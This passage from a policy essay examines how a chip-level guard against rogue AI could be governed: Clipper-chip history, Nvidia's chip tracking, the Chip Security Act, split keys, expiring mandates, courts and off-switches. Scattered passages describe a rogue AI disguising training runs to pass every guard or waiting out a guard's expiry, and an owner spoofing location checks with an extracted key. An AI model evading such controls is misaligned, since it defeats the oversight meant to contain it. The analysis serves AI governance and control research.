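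Restraining owners requires public authority, as policing does. But police generally need some reason for suspicion before they search someone's house, while a guard that reads every computing job searches everyone all the time. It would also keep many of its methods secret, because publishing them would help a rogue. Its daily work would therefore be more like a security service's than a police force's, even if it were legally a regulator.

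A government could keep the guard's powers closer to those of the police by letting it count operations on every chip but read a customer's data only when a judge found grounds for suspicion. This would protect most customers' privacy and still block large training runs, but it would miss most small fine-tuning jobs, which rarely give grounds for suspicion beforehand.

The army is the natural choice to run the guard if the rogue AI belongs to a foreign enemy or is attacking power grids. Soldiers can act quickly and outside the country, but guarding civilian chips would permanently involve the army in ordinary business, which most democracies try hard to prevent. A guard that could refuse any job, change its own rules and allow no appeals would in effect be sovereign over computing.

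The form of control can also change without anyone deciding that it should, as when a guard that works for the owner starts reporting to a government. Nvidia recently took a small step of that kind with its own chips.

### From Clipper to the H20

The closest early precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency designed to encrypt telephone calls and the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decode the calls.

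Opponents objected that the government would hold the keys to everyone's conversations. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze also found a technical flaw. Each call carried a data field that the police needed for decoding, protected by a checksum of only 16 bits. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, few enough for a user to find a forged field that passed. The chip would then encrypt the call normally, but the police couldn't decode it. Few customers bought the phones, and by 1996 the scheme had effectively ended.

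Clipper failed partly because people could buy a phone without the chip or use encryption software that anybody could copy. A customer who wants thousands of leading AI chips has far fewer alternatives, so a guard built into those chips could succeed commercially where Clipper didn't. Such a guard is also more worrying, because buyers couldn't reject a bad one as easily.

China raised a similar objection to American chips on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any back doors, and the regulator doesn't seem to have published evidence of one. Even so, Chinese officials began within weeks to discourage companies from buying the H20. A proposal to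 check where chips are had been enough to damage trust in them, and a guard would do much more than check a chip's location.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in August 2025 with a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He cited the Clipper chip and argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. He said the features that let owners locate or erase their phones remotely are different because they are optional software under the user's control.

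Nvidia has since moved some way from that position. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" based outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the American export-control agency. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.2% of the world's stock. It isn't a kill switch, and Nvidia hasn't said that it will build one.

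### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before companies export them. According to Legis1, the department would have 180 days after enactment to put the main requirements in place.

The method has changed as the bill has moved through Congress. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed on-site audits, certifications by American companies that kept control of the chips, or "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Given the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away, but an owner who had extracted the chip's signing key could answer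 from somewhere else.

In August, the House Rules Committee (2025) posted an amendment to the defence bill that would have required location verification within a year. Another, from the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, is more cautious and starts with an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably detect illegally diverted or accessed chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks on chips, argues that ping-based checks protect privacy and that officials could safely approve more exports if they could verify where chips were. The privacy argument is fairly good for this method, because a timed reply shows roughly where a chip is and not what it is computing, but it doesn't apply to a guard that reads the jobs chips run.

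The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

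The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, while Legis1 reports a 42 to 0 vote. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders planned to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers and advocates in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) said the bill's chances improved in November after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

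The bill still wasn't law on December 3, 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time that day. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

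Foster's next plan is much closer to a guard. According to Newsroom America, he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could stop a chip by not renewing its licence. In two years, proposals have moved from locating chips to deciding whether they may run, and each could reuse much of what the previous one required.

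### Splitting the key

An obvious safeguard is to divide control, so that nobody can change the guard's rules alone. Cryptographers have known how to split a key since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method based on simple geometry. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Somebody draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, then gives one point to each of three holders:

y = 7 + 3x, so the holders get 10, 13 and 16

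Any two holders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. A single holder can't, because a line through one point can start at any height. To require k holders, the method uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret.

Once the holders have put the guard's key together, anyone with a copy can use it again without them. Requiring separate signatures for each change, as suggested earlier for the guard's updates, avoids this weakness.

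Splitting control makes abuse harder and deadlock easier. If there are n holders and a change needs k of them, the number who can block it is

b = n − k + 1

so each extra signature required means that one fewer holder can prevent a change. The table takes five holders and supposes that each independently has a 90% chance of approving an urgent repair in time.

| Signatures needed | Holders who can block | Chance that the repair passes |
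|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 99.95% |
| 3 | 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 92% |
| 5 | 1 | 59% |

Rivals won't vote independently, though. Suppose the American government, an American chip maker, the Chinese government, a Chinese chip maker, and an international inspectorate each hold one key. Changing the guard requires four signatures, so neither country can do it without a signature from the other, even with the inspectorate's help.

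Suppose the inspectorate discovers on Monday that a rogue AI is using a disguise that every guard accepts. The American chip maker has a repair ready on Tuesday. The Americans and the inspectorate provide three signatures, but the repair can't be installed without the Chinese holders. They refuse to sign because they have had only one day to examine a large update and suspect that it contains a hidden off switch. They offer their own repair, and the Americans reject it for the same reason. The flaw stays open even though everyone is acting in good faith. Meanwhile, a rogue AI with 52,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under six days.

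Requiring only three signatures would end this deadlock, but either country could then rewrite the rules by winning over the inspectorate. It would be better to set different thresholds for different actions, as the Guillotine design does with its administrators. Any two holders could pause all large training runs, and a simple counter on each chip would enforce the pause. Changing the rules would still take four signatures. The pause would end after 14 days unless four holders extended it.

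Two holders could misuse that power to hurt or threaten a rival. If each holder could join only two pauses a year, there could be at most five 14-day pauses, or 70 days in total, and one country acting alone could cause at most 28 days. That might be tolerable. But however the keys were divided, the holders might still disagree after 14 days about whether to reopen the chips with a known flaw or extend the pause.

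The key holders also have to be independent of one another in practice. The two halves of each Clipper key were to go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a part of the Treasury Department, which both answered to the same president. The American government could probably order the American chip maker to sign, so about three parties effectively control the five keys in the example.

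Sastry and colleagues suggested requiring several parties' consent for risky training runs, and the flexHEG designers want updates to a chip's rules to require joint approval. Either would be much better than a single controller. But joint approval protects only the parties with a vote, so two great powers could agree on rules that kept every other country from training large models.

### Expiry dates and who renews

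An expiry date on a power works badly when the person who holds the power can extend it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American state of emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by its own vote, but a Supreme Court decision in 1983 made such votes ineffective, and Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. When Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency at the Mexican border, President Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

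Expiry is a much stronger check if somebody else has to act to renew the power. In March 2020, a section of the Patriot Act that the government had used to collect business records lapsed because Congress and the president failed to agree on an extension. If a legislature had a 90% chance of renewing the guard's mandate every two years, the mandate would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten votes. If the chance of renewal were 99% each time, the mandate would have a 90% chance of surviving all ten, so this safeguard depends on legislators who are willing to refuse renewal.

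It would be safer for only the controller's authority to expire. The chips would keep running under a simple fixed limit, which nobody could change until the legislature had appointed a new controller. If the guard switched off on a known date instead, a patient rogue would wait for it. If the chips stopped, the controller could threaten legislators with the loss of the world's AI services unless they renewed its power. Goertzel's Nanny had a date for handing over power but no arrangement like this to ensure that it happened.

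### Rules, courts and owners

Published rules tell customers what is allowed and make it harder for a controller to broaden the meaning of "rogue" in private. Publishing a limit on the size of a training run wouldn't help anyone evade it much, but publishing the methods for detecting disguised runs would. Customers accused of breaking a rule would therefore know what the rule was, but perhaps not the evidence against them.

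The controller could also publish how often it approves jobs from different applicants. Suppose it approved 198 of 200 jobs from its own contractors and 180 of 200 from their competitors. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The controller might say the competitors' jobs were riskier, but it would have to defend the difference.

Courts can hear that defence, but a lawsuit can take years, and a lab that wins after three years has lost its chance to compete. The law could make delay count against the controller, for example by requiring a held job to be released after 14 days unless a judge had seen evidence against it. That would also release some rogue jobs because the controller couldn't present the evidence in time.

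Secrecy is another difficulty, because it can leave a court hearing only one side. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance mostly hears only from the government. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that the court had rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications since 1979. Its presiding judge replied that about a quarter of applications over a recent three-month period had changed substantially before approval, so the court was a stronger check than its few refusals suggest. A court for AI chips would do better if an independent lawyer with access to the secret evidence argued the customer's side.

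Owners could also have the right to remove the guard. This would be the most direct protection against a controller who won't leave, but it would sacrifice most of the protection against dishonest owners. A compromise would make removal possible but slow and public. An owner might have to give 60 days' notice, during which inspectors could visit. After removal, the chips could run models but not connect in large groups. These rules would deter a criminal and reassure an honest company, but they wouldn't stop an owner willing to be seen breaking them, such as a government that had decided to leave the agreement.

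### The person who can say stop

Some technology companies now want a person to be able to stop any AI. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

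Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar demand in October. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports his view that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

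A guard that met this standard wouldn't resist its own removal, which deals with one of the worst possibilities. But the standard leaves open who authorises the person. An office assistant's owner does this, but for a guard, the authorised person might be the controller that everybody else wants to remove.

Stopping a guard also has much larger consequences than stopping an assistant. If the chips keep running without the guard, a rogue AI can get in, and if they stop, the world's computing can shut down. Letting many people stop the guard makes an accident or a bribe more likely, but letting only one person do it makes that person a new controller. The off switch would therefore need the same safeguards as the rules. Two holders would have to act together to use it, a simple limit on training would stay in force while the guard was off, and a larger group would have to vote before the same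 guard or a different one took over.
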